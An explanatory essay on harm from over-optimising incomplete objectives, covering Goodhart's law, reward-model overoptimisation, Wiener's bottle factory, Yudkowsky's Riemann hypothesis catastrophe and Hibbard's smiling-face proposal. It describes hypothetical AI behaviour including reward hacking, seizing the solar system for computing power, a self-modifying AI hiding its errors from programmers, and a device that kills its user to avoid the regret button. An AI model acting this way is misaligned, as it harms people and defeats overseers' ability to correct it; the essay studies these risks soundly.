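# Negative side effects of over-optimising an incomplete objective: from Yudkowsky's early warnings to the paperclip maximiser and corporate pollution

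## What an incomplete objective is and how it does harm

An objective is a quantity that a system, person or organisation is meant to increase, such as a game score, a quarter's profit or the minutes people spend watching videos. It is incomplete when it gives no weight to some of the things people value. Almost every written objective is incomplete. This usually does little damage, but it becomes harmful when a person or machine pursues the objective hard, because anything left out can then be sacrificed to increase the quantity. Researchers in AI safety call the result a negative side effect, which is harm to something outside the objective caused by pursuing it. The same pattern occurs in factories and companies, and people told stories about it long before computers existed.

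### A cleaner paid by the room

A hotel might pay its cleaner a fixed sum for each room finished. The hotel wants clean rooms, but cleanliness is hard to measure, so a supervisor looks in from the door and counts the room if the bed looks tidy and the bin is empty. The count is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the hotel wants. Optimisation is whatever the cleaner does to raise the count. The omitted values are the things the hotel and its guests care about that the count does not measure, such as a scrubbed bath.

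Suppose the shift lasts 480 minutes. Before the new pay rule, the cleaner did 12 rooms at 30 minutes each and lost the other two hours to fetching supplies and waiting for the lift. Now that pay depends on the number of rooms cleaned, the cleaner loads the trolley properly in the morning, cuts the lost time to an unavoidable half hour, and finishes 15 rooms. Each room is as clean as before, so the incomplete objective has only helped so far.

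The harm arises because the cleaner's time is limited and scrubbing baths uses some of it. To fit in a sixteenth room, and more after that, the cleaner leaves baths unscrubbed. Eighteen rooms leave 25 minutes for each, and thirty leave 15. The cleaner has nothing against clean baths, but scrubbing them earns nothing and takes time that could earn something.

The first minutes of cleaning to be cut are probably the ones guests miss least, so the hotel may still benefit at 17 or 18 rooms. At 30, the bathrooms are filthy. Somewhere in between, another finished room starts to cost the hotel more than it brings in, and pushing the count past that point is over-optimisation.

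*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this structure and a theorem on when the harm is unavoidable. In the model, a person cares about many attributes of the world, a constraint rules out having more of all of them at once, and the machine's objective includes only some. The constraint matters because leaving out an attribute may do no harm if it uses none of the scarce resource or rises along with an attribute that is included. For example, a cleaner who opens the window while making the bed airs the room with no extra effort, however the cleaner is paid.

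### Weak and strong optimisation

The cleaner's numbers are invented, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a curve of the same shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They worked at OpenAI with language models of the GPT-3 generation. The objective when tuning such models is often the score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

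One of their methods makes optimisation pressure easy to picture. The language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With *n* = 1 there is no selection at all, and a larger *n* means more pressure. As *n* grows, the chosen answers drift away from what the model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues expressed the drift as a distance *d*, the square root of a standard statistical measure of how far two probability distributions differ. With the starting score set at zero, the gold score followed

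$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on such things as the proxy's size and how much data it learned from. While *d* is small the gold score climbs. It peaks at *d* = α/2β, and by *d* = α/β the whole gain has gone. They chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted well. More training data for the proxy gave better gold scores. A penalty for drifting from the original model gave no better trade between drift and gold score, and worked much like stopping early.

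The gold model only stood in for people, and the experiment's proxies failed because they were learned imperfectly, whereas the hotel's proxy failed because the pay rule left out baths. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the rise and fall, but weaker evidence for the three steps that produce it in the hotel.

The early improvement also makes the later decline hard to predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says of optimisers in general that a proxy can look sound under weak optimisation, then fail with little or no warning when strong optimisation takes the system into unfamiliar conditions. A hotel that tried its pay rule for a week and saw 15 clean rooms a day would keep the rule. One proposed remedy, mentioned in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), is to limit how strongly the system optimises. A "quantiliser" chooses among options at random, favouring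 those that score higher, whereas an ordinary optimiser always takes the top one.

### Side effects, reward hacking and learned goals

Suppose the cleaner, in a hurry, splashes bleach over a guest's coat. The rooms are finished, but the damage to the coat is a side effect, a harm to something the count doesn't measure. Now suppose the supervisor stops looking in and reads the count off a sheet on the trolley, and the cleaner ticks rooms that nobody has entered. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the same distinction. Side effects occur when designers leave out features that seemed irrelevant but turn out to matter, while reward hacking exploits a loophole in how the designers specified the reward.

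Side effects and reward hacking can be hard to tell apart. An unscrubbed bath is a side effect if the hotel only meant to count tidy beds, but close to reward hacking if it meant the count to measure cleanliness. It helps to ask whether the hotel actually got what it was counting.

Systems that acquire their goals through training can fail in a different way. Suppose the hotel trains a robot by rewarding it for every finished room, and the curtains in the training rooms always happen to be open when the work is done. The robot may learn the goal of opening curtains, because open curtains always accompanied the reward. In a new hotel, it then opens the curtains in every room and leaves the beds alone. The reward was for finishing rooms, not opening curtains, and even a perfectly specified reward might not have prevented this.

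Researchers distinguish these problems as outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether people give a system the right goal, and inner alignment concerns whether the system comes to pursue the goal it was given. The curtain robot is an inner alignment failure. An incomplete objective is an outer alignment failure; the cleaner with the bleach, for example, is doing just what the rule rewards. Both can happen at once. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system falls short of its training objective, and that this objective is itself at best a proxy for what people wanted.

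### Goodhart's law

That title refers to Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years as an adviser at the Bank of England. In 1975 he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." A question-and-answer text from Lancaster University gives a silly but clear example. Policy-makers who want slower population growth restrict the sale of wedding rings. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying, so ring sales no longer track births.

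Goodhart's law is best known in the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with this reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

Several different things can cause the collapse, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort them into four kinds:

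- Regressional: selecting on the measure also selects for luck. The cleaner with the month's highest count is probably good, and probably also had the easy floor.
- Extremal: the measure and the goal went together in the ordinary range and part company outside it, as rooms and cleanliness do somewhere between 15 and 30 a day.
- Causal: someone acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the grades.
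- Adversarial: another party with other aims exploits the measure. In a story they tell with some doubt about its truth, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Reward hacking falls under Goodhart's law, usually as the causal or adversarial kind. A side effect falls under it when the damaged thing was part of what the hotel wanted. Finished rooms and clean baths, for example, rose together until the idle time ran out, and then stopped rising together. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) places harm from omitted preferences under Goodhart's law in this way, with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell as its example. If the hotel tips its waste bleach into a neighbour's stream and does not care that the fish die, Goodhart's law does not apply, because the room count measures what the hotel wants as well as it did before. Economists call such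 harm an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not in its price. Goodhart's law does not define the curtain robot's failure but helps to explain it, since open curtains were a reliable sign of a finished room until a machine started optimising for them.

The popular wording also makes the law sound more certain than it is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure higher becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Whether either form holds depends largely on how often extreme differences between the measure and the goal occur.

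Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two cases. In the first, the goal *G* and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more. Selecting for ever higher *M* then keeps raising *G* without limit. If the two are independent and the goal has three times the variance of the discrepancy, each extra point of *M* brings about three quarters of a point of *G* on average. The correlation between *M* and *G* still fades towards zero among the top scorers, so *M* is in one sense no longer a good measure, even though selecting for it still raises *G*. They call this case benign. In the second case, very large discrepancies occur fairly often and are tied to poor outcomes. Under one choice of parameters, doubling the threshold on *M* cuts the expected *G* to about a quarter, and raising the threshold further drives it towards zero.

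So noise alone does not necessarily make optimisation harmful. Gao and colleagues reason similarly that if well-behaved noise had been the only flaw in their proxy, the gold score should have kept rising. It fell, so the proxy must have had another flaw. Optimisation does harm only when very high readings come mainly from things that hurt the goal. This happens at the hotel once the idle time is gone, because the length of the shift is fixed.

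### Midas, Wiener and Samuel

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved when his food did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open with this story because his wish was an incomplete statement of what he wanted. He also wanted to eat, but he left that out of the wish because he assumed he would still be able to.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, applied the moral of such tales to computers. In an unpublished 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he predicted that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do." *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gave the warning its best-known form. Wiener wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt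 its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points but lose the country if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

Wiener's argument depended as much on speed as on incompleteness. People control machines through feedback, and a machine that acts faster than they can respond can finish the damage before they know there is any. He concluded that when nobody can intervene, people need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want. He pointed to IBM's checkers program, which learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

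That programmer was Arthur Samuel, and he replied in *Science* in September of the same year. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), and that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported him insisting that a machine can do nothing until someone shows it how to proceed. In draft comments, Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation."

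Samuel had a fair answer to anyone who feared a machine with a will of its own, and Wiener had invited it by reviving Samuel Butler's prophecy that machines would take control of mankind. But that answer doesn't address the bottle factory, where the machine has no will and the harm comes from what the owner left out of its objective. Nobody told the machine to fill the warehouse with bottles. That followed from the goal of maximum output, as exactly the kind of subsidiary intention Samuel described. Samuel's account also fits hand-written programs better than systems that learn, where no programmer chooses most of the rules.

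### Five questions to ask of a case

Wiener described the bottle factory in only one sentence, but that is enough to answer the questions that matter for any case of this kind.

1. What did the objective count? Bottles produced.
2. What did it leave out? Whether anyone would buy them.
3. How hard did the system pursue it? At maximum productivity, for six months too long.
4. Who suffered the harm? The owner, who had also chosen the objective.
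5. What could have prevented it? A limit on unsold stock, or sales figures reaching someone who could stop the line in time.

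## The Riemann hypothesis machine: Yudkowsky's warning of 2001

Wiener's bottle factory only bankrupts its owner, but a machine with the same flaw kills everyone in a scenario that people worried about advanced AI were already discussing by 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) named it the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Someone asks an AI to solve a famous problem in mathematics. To get enough computing power, the AI turns the whole solar system, including the people in it, into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible.

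Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By "Friendly AI" he meant AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, even after it has far outgrown human intelligence. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, if true, would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value.

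Yudkowsky wrote in his glossary that, as he recalled, he first heard this version of the scenario, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He gave no date or publication, so Minsky is the likely but undocumented source. The same entry links variants of the idea to James Hogan's 1979 novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*.

### Subgoals and supergoals

Yudkowsky called something wanted for its own sake a supergoal, and something wanted only because it leads to something else a subgoal. Putting a dry sponge in water, for example, is a subgoal of having a wet sponge, which is probably a subgoal of cleaning something. He then described how an ideal planner would choose between actions. In symbols, the desirability of an action *a* is

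$$D(a)=\sum_{s} P(s\mid a)\sum_{i} w_i\,F_i(s)$$

Here *s* runs over the states of the world that might follow, and *P* is the probability of each state. *F* is how far a state fulfils supergoal *i*, and *w* is how much that supergoal counts. The planner chooses the action with the highest total.

Subgoals do not appear in the formula. A planner that could compute it in full would judge every plan by the supergoals alone, so it would never let a subgoal defeat the supergoal it serves. Real planners have limited computing power, so they break a plan into subgoals and work on them one at a time. This saves effort, but it also lets them pursue a subgoal in a way that defeats its supergoal. Yudkowsky called this error a "subgoal stomp" and compared it to putting on your shoes before your socks.

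Yudkowsky saw two ways the catastrophe could happen. An AI with good supergoals might fail to foresee what its plan would do, or its builders might make the proof its only supergoal.

### An AI that fails to look ahead

A Friendly AI would work on the Riemann hypothesis because someone had asked it to and it had the wider goal of granting people's requests. Destroying the solar system would defeat that goal and probably kill the person who wanted the proof. The AI could do this only by mistake, either because it used too little computing power to check the consequences or because it did not know enough to predict them.

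Yudkowsky proposed to catch such mistakes with layers of checks. People know without much thought that dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window needs more care than opening a bottle of Coke. An AI could use a similarly crude test, such as how many grams of matter an action will affect, to decide how far ahead to look. It could invent plans with quick local rules, then check the whole plan once before acting. He noted that the test might miss a large effect if the AI produced it through thousands of actions, each too small to trigger the test. He did not expect an AI capable of harming anyone to have this problem, but he did not think it was safe to assume so.

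He had two further reasons for confidence. He thought foresight improves with intelligence, so an AI able to dismantle planets should also notice the people living on them. He also expected small failures to come first, with a hundred innocent mistakes before one that made an AI harmful at all, and several dozen crashes before a catastrophic one. Programmers would see the problems in the laboratory, and the AI would learn from each mistake because it would regard the result as bad.

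Yudkowsky's own "Nightmare Scenario" was an exception to this. In it, a young AI that can rewrite itself makes an error that ruins its goals, and the programmers miss it. The AI is then too immature to find the error, and by the time the damage appears, the AI can hide it. Yudkowsky proposed improving error detection and making it harder for a single mistake to corrupt the whole goal system.

### An AI with only one goal

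If the proof is the AI's only supergoal, the catastrophe involves no mistake in reasoning. Yudkowsky thought that building such a machine would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". He explained that a person who wants the hypothesis proved wants it for some further reason. They want someone to be able to learn the answer, and they don't want the proof badly enough to kill six billion people. Those reasons limit what they would do to get it. When a programmer makes the request alone the machine's final goal, the reasons and their limits are lost.

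The hotel made a milder version of the same error when its pay rule turned a means of pleasing guests into the cleaner's goal. But the cleaner has other goals, such as staying out of prison, and would probably not burn down the hotel to finish faster. The Riemann machine has no other goals to restrain it, because its objective counts only whether there is a proof.

Yudkowsky thought that worrying about safety could lead people to make this error. Someone afraid that an AI will find loopholes may want to give it a command with no exceptions. But making the command absolute does not help the AI understand it, and it removes the information that would show when the command has stopped making sense. He recommended giving the AI the reasons for a request as well as the request. He also observed that the scenario is alarming only because everyone who hears it, sceptics included, can tell that the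 AI has done something terrible. People therefore already have the knowledge the AI lacks, and he hoped to build an AI that fully understood it.

Yudkowsky wrote that converting the solar system remains desirable even if it brings only a minute gain, when nothing in the goal concerns the way things are now. This was his answer to the objection that nobody needs a whole solar system to prove a theorem. It appears in his discussion of "convergent" subgoals, which are means that serve many different ends, such as getting more computing power.

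An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the machine expects to find a proof with probability 0.99 on its present computers, and 0.999 if it converts the solar system. If the proof is its only supergoal, with a weight of 1, the options score 0.99 and 0.999, so it converts the solar system for a gain of 0.009. If human survival is a second supergoal with a weight of 0.01, leaving people alone scores 1.00. Conversion, which kills everyone, still scores 0.999, so the machine leaves people alone.

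However, if the present computers offered only an even chance of a proof, leaving people alone would score 0.51 and the machine would again choose conversion, because its objective includes human life but gives it too little weight.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a goal that a machine can finish. Yudkowsky noted that once a machine has met a goal that no later event can undo, every action scores the same, and the machine might stop, keep pursuing a leftover subgoal or act at random. It has a reason to take over the solar system only until it finds the proof, but it could kill everyone in that time.

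### Confidence in 2001 and after

Yudkowsky had once been more dismissive. In a March 2000 mailing-list message, *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, he explained that when he called certain imagined behaviour of a "Power" (a vastly superhuman intelligence) stupid, he meant "reasoning which is not plausible at the postulated level of intelligence". He wrote that even simple planning programs of the day could avoid a subgoal that interfered with a supergoal.

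That answers the fear of an AI that fails to look ahead, but not the fear of one whose only goal is the proof. *Creating Friendly AI* took this second danger seriously fifteen months later, though it treated it as avoidable. Yudkowsky wrote that convergent subgoals are "not a killer problem" for Friendly AI, because a subgoal matters only when it serves a supergoal. If a system's supergoals include people's welfare, the usefulness of their atoms gives it no reason to take them. This is correct, but it assumes that the builders have already got the supergoals right. Yudkowsky recognised this, and wrote that the pull towards total conversion was the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence was Friendly.

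The prediction that failures will appear early, in the laboratory, has the same limit. It holds for mistakes that the AI's own goals would lead it to correct, and small failures have indeed come first in today's language-model agents. But a machine whose only goal is a proof has no such mistakes to correct. It becomes more dangerous as it becomes more intelligent, but while it is weak it can do little except mathematics, so it looks like a good mathematician, much as the hotel's pay rule looks sound in its first week.

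Yudkowsky later warned on his home page that most of his old writing was obsolete, and that readers should treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of another person with the same name. In later essays, he also described an argument he had believed when he was younger. He had thought that if moral value is real, a superintelligence will probably discover it and act on it, and that if it isn't real, a world in which AI kills everyone is no worse than this one. He had concluded that people should build the AI either way.

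Yudkowsky gave up this argument in the early 2000s. Its flaw is that knowing what is valuable does not make a machine pursue it. Two superintelligences could know the same facts and do opposite things if they differed only in one added step that changes "maximise value" to "minimise value". In *Creating Friendly AI*, written while he was changing his mind, Yudkowsky accepts that an intelligent machine can have a lethal goal, but expects sensible programmers to avoid giving it one.

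### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, without a human-readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

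Anthropic had tried a more direct request that August when, by its own account, a staff member told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and an unreleased research version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

The successful attempt needed much more human direction. In his announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge traces the main steps from 6 October to 16 November. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and steered Claude towards the right version of the full problem. Their argument derives from one by Stepanov, which settles a related question about function fields. Stepanov's method uses a kind of multiplicity that is hard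 to find in the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a similar account from *Quanta Magazine*, which described months of repeated work guided by an expert.

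The proof alarmed Yudkowsky. In a reaction Mowshowitz also quotes, he called the hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expected the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a private company producing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is short of the 90% needed for weapons, though the same production line might reach that level. In 2001 he had counted on rising intelligence to make catastrophic mistakes less likely, but by 2026 the speed of the rise itself frightened him.

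An AI has now received more or less the request in the scenario, and it did not dismantle the solar system. This is evidence against one version of the danger, in which solving the problem takes a planet's worth of hardware, because the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis arrived well before any ability to dismantle planets. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that fails to look ahead, since Alpöge was guiding the work and Claude had no known means of doing anything so drastic.

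The proof does not test the single-goal machine. Claude's developers trained it to serve users within many constraints, and a request for a proof is one of many tasks it might receive. Typing that request did not make the proof its final goal. The failed attempt in August shows the difference better than the success in November. Claude stopped without a proof and gave the people who had asked a useful partial result. A machine whose only goal was the proof would have valued a partial result only as a step towards it, and would have had good reason to look for more computers.

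## Molecular smiling faces: a proxy for happiness taken to its limit

Human happiness is a more promising objective than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it covers more of what people value. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), who worked on data visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building machines with this objective. He rejected rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought rules were always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

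He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. In this design, the proxy for happiness is the recogniser's output.

Hibbard saw part of the danger himself and warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, because the machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the model of a mother, who values each child and attends most to the one in need.

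### From mannequins to smiley faces

*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) attacked Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting the politics of AI safety. In the mailing-list argument that followed, Yudkowsky replied that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy Hibbard's objective, as would a euphoric drug. The design would seem to work until the machine had the power to replace people. A year later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced the mannequins with tiny smiley faces covering the solar system. By June 2006, a draft book chapter that named Hibbard described molecular faces filling the galaxy.

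Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two pictures apart is a different ability from sorting them into wanted and unwanted. Sorting requires a standard, which the pictures do not contain. A superintelligence could therefore see every difference between a molecule and a person and still count both as smiles. It would not necessarily correct its standard either. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI *is* the code, so nobody hands it the code to inspect and return if faulty.

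This disposes of the contradiction. It does not explain why a machine trained on real smiles would end up with such a strange standard.

### Many concepts fit the same examples

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) approaches that question through an old story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance. The tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be untrue, and Yudkowsky says he could find no first-hand report of it.

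The argument does not depend on the story. There are eight possible pictures made of three pixels, each black or white. If a trainer sorts five of them into two classes, each of the other three could belong to either class, so eight complete classifications agree with the trainer's labels. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible pictures, a number nearly 20,000 digits long. A million labelled examples would leave almost all of them unlabelled. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others, determines how it classifies the rest, and that bias may not match what the trainer had in mind.

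In Yudkowsky's version of Hibbard's case, a machine is trained to tell smiles from frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Years later, it encounters a molecular smiley face for the first time. The training examples are consistent with both a rule that counts this as a smile and a rule that doesn't. People exclude it at once because they consider what they want from the machine, but classifying the training examples never required that kind of judgement.

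Some new cases are hard even for people to judge. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was long disputed. A machine could not learn from pictures of the living and the dead in ancient Greece whether ending her life support was murder, because the question had never come up there.

A recogniser that only sorts photographs does little harm when it gets an odd case wrong. Such errors become dangerous when a powerful machine manufactures whatever the recogniser scores highly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smiling person weighs 70 kilograms and scores 1, while a fake face weighs a millionth of a gram and is so unconvincing that it scores only 0.001. The matter in one person makes 70 billion fakes, which together score 70 million. A machine maximising the total would therefore look for cases like this, where the proxy differs from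 the intended concept, because they yield a much higher score from the same amount of matter.

More training examples might repair the recogniser, but a smile would still be only a sign of happiness. Yudkowsky added that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

### What Hibbard's revision fixed

By 2006 Hibbard had changed the design, and he complained that Yudkowsky was attacking the old one. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with two sets of processes that keep learning. One set learns to recognise people and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognises reinforces it. The other learns how to act, and its reward is happiness as recognised by the first set. Long-term happiness counts heavily, and unhappiness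 counts for more than happiness. People who die may stay in the calculation at the lowest possible value.

That last provision removes the reward for killing unhappy people, but it can create another problem. If the machine adds everyone's scores together, each person born will eventually die and count at the lowest value for ever, so preventing births raises the total. Hibbard later asked for a method of combining scores, such as averaging, that would not push the number of people up or down.

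The revision partly answers the objection about drugs. Giving heavy weight to the long term rules out a drug that brings a week of pleasure and years of misery. It doesn't rule out a drug that works for life, unless people have already trained the recogniser not to count drugged bliss as happiness. Continued learning also helps as the world changes. Someone can object the first time a molecular face appears, provided the machine is still weak enough for the objection to matter.

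The revision does less to solve the problem of the faces. It changes the proxy from smiles to agreement, so Yudkowsky replaced the smiley faces with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard replied that people overwhelmingly agree that such a speaker isn't human, and that a mind rewarded for agreeing with people will learn this too. Hibbard is right as long as real people supply the agreement. But the machine also learns who counts as a person, and it learns this from those it already counts. If it ever counts the speakers as people, it will treat their chirps as agreement that they are people.

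Hibbard had the stronger argument on one point. Reinforcement learning frames a problem as learning to repeat what earns reward, and many algorithms fit that description. Yudkowsky had described how a design of this kind could fail, but had not shown that every such design must. He declined to examine Hibbard's new design at length and dismissed its refinements as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, though he added a footnote describing the two-layer system. The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on Yudkowsky's chapter when it was reprinted in 2012, complained that it gave engineers no practical advice and jumped to superhuman AI without explaining how anyone would get there.

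### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky tests whether a designer could avoid these problems by writing the goal down instead of giving examples. He imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind but contains a small time machine that resets time more often in some futures than in others. If it resets 99% of the futures in which a fair coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, the probability of tails rises from 50% to 99%.

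The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. He tells the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. Yudkowsky patches this wish once and then runs through other outcomes that the son would dislike. Turned into clauses, they make this sequence:

| The wish now asks for the mother to be | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| far from the building's centre | The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air |
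| outside, with the building in one piece | She falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck |
| also alive | She gets out with terrible burns |
| also healthy | A giant purple monster seizes her and leaves her traumatised |
| also calm | A wormhole drops her on a desert island, far from everyone she knows |
| also in touch with family and friends | Somebody else dies in the rescue |

The next clause would need exceptions too. Most people would accept the death of the family dog if it had run to fetch a fireman, but they might hesitate over a convicted murderer who died trying to save her. People don't have these rules worked out in advance. They imagine an outcome, dislike it and write a clause against it, so the wish grows towards a list of their verdicts on every possible future. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

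The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it steers away from futures in which anyone presses it. The designers meant the button to signal that something had gone wrong, but the pump detects only whether someone presses it. So when the son reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it.

How much harm the pump does depends on how strongly it favours longer distances. Suppose that without the pump, the mother has a one in ten chance of a rescuer carrying her 50 metres and a one in a million chance of an explosion throwing her 200. If the pump favours the longer distance by a factor of 100, rescue is still a thousand times more likely than the explosion. If the factor is ten million, the explosion is a hundred times more likely than rescue. The wish is equally badly worded in both cases, but with the weaker pump the son would probably get his mother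 back and think it was a good wish.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, which gives the general claim its usual name, holds that any simple goal proposed as the only one an AI needs is almost certainly wrong. Complexity here means the length of the shortest exact description. The claim goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If goodness could be described in one line, an intelligent machine could still lack it, but building a good one might be fairly easy.

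### Adding and multiplying

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that leaving certain values out of even a long description of human values would lose nearly everything worthwhile. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. A mind that didn't care whether its feelings were about something real might enjoy the sense of discovery while discovering nothing. A mind with no concern for conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this was possible. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would be worst.

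Yudkowsky claimed that more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal, not that every one would be. He also said the argument rested on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts. The essay illustrates the claim more than it proves it.

Whether the claim is true depends on how values combine. Take five components of a good future, say consciousness, variety, friendship, discovery and contact with reality, and score each from 0 to 1. They might add up, with equal weights, or they might multiply:

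$$V_{\text{add}}=\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5}{5}\qquad V_{\text{mult}}=x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$$

| Levels of the five components | Value if they add | Value if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Four at 1, one at 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* offers a way to interpret such numbers. A future is worth less than half as much as the best achievable one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction would be preferable to it. By extension, a future worth 0.8 is as good as an 80% chance of the best future and a 20% chance of extinction. That is a grave loss, but still far better than an empty universe.

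Consciousness probably multiplies the value of other things, since friendship and discovery seem to be worth little if nobody experiences them. Bach's fugues probably just add to the total, because a world that lost one of them would keep nearly all its worth. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) discusses value as a product of factors as part of his argument that the best futures are fragile. A real set of values is likely to include both kinds of component, in which case the damage depends on which component the designer forgot.

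A component left out of the objective does not necessarily fall to zero. The cleaner who opened the window while making the bed, for example, aired the room without being paid for it. The molecular faces are also poor evidence for fragility. If Yudkowsky was right about Hibbard's machine, it would have missed almost everything at once. A galaxy of molecular faces contains none of the five components, so it scores zero under both rules.

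### Slightly wrong values

*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines the broader lesson that many readers took from Yudkowsky, that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong values leads to worthless outcomes. The best formal support Carlsmith found for it is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Two sets of values may agree about familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, where the option that one set ranks highest may be no better than a random option by the standards of the other.

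Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter, because somebody still has to show when and why the agreement breaks down. He also passes on Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are a rather special kind of small error, because they delete a whole value. In the table above, deleting one of the five multiplied components reduces the product to zero, whereas getting all five slightly wrong leaves more than half of it.

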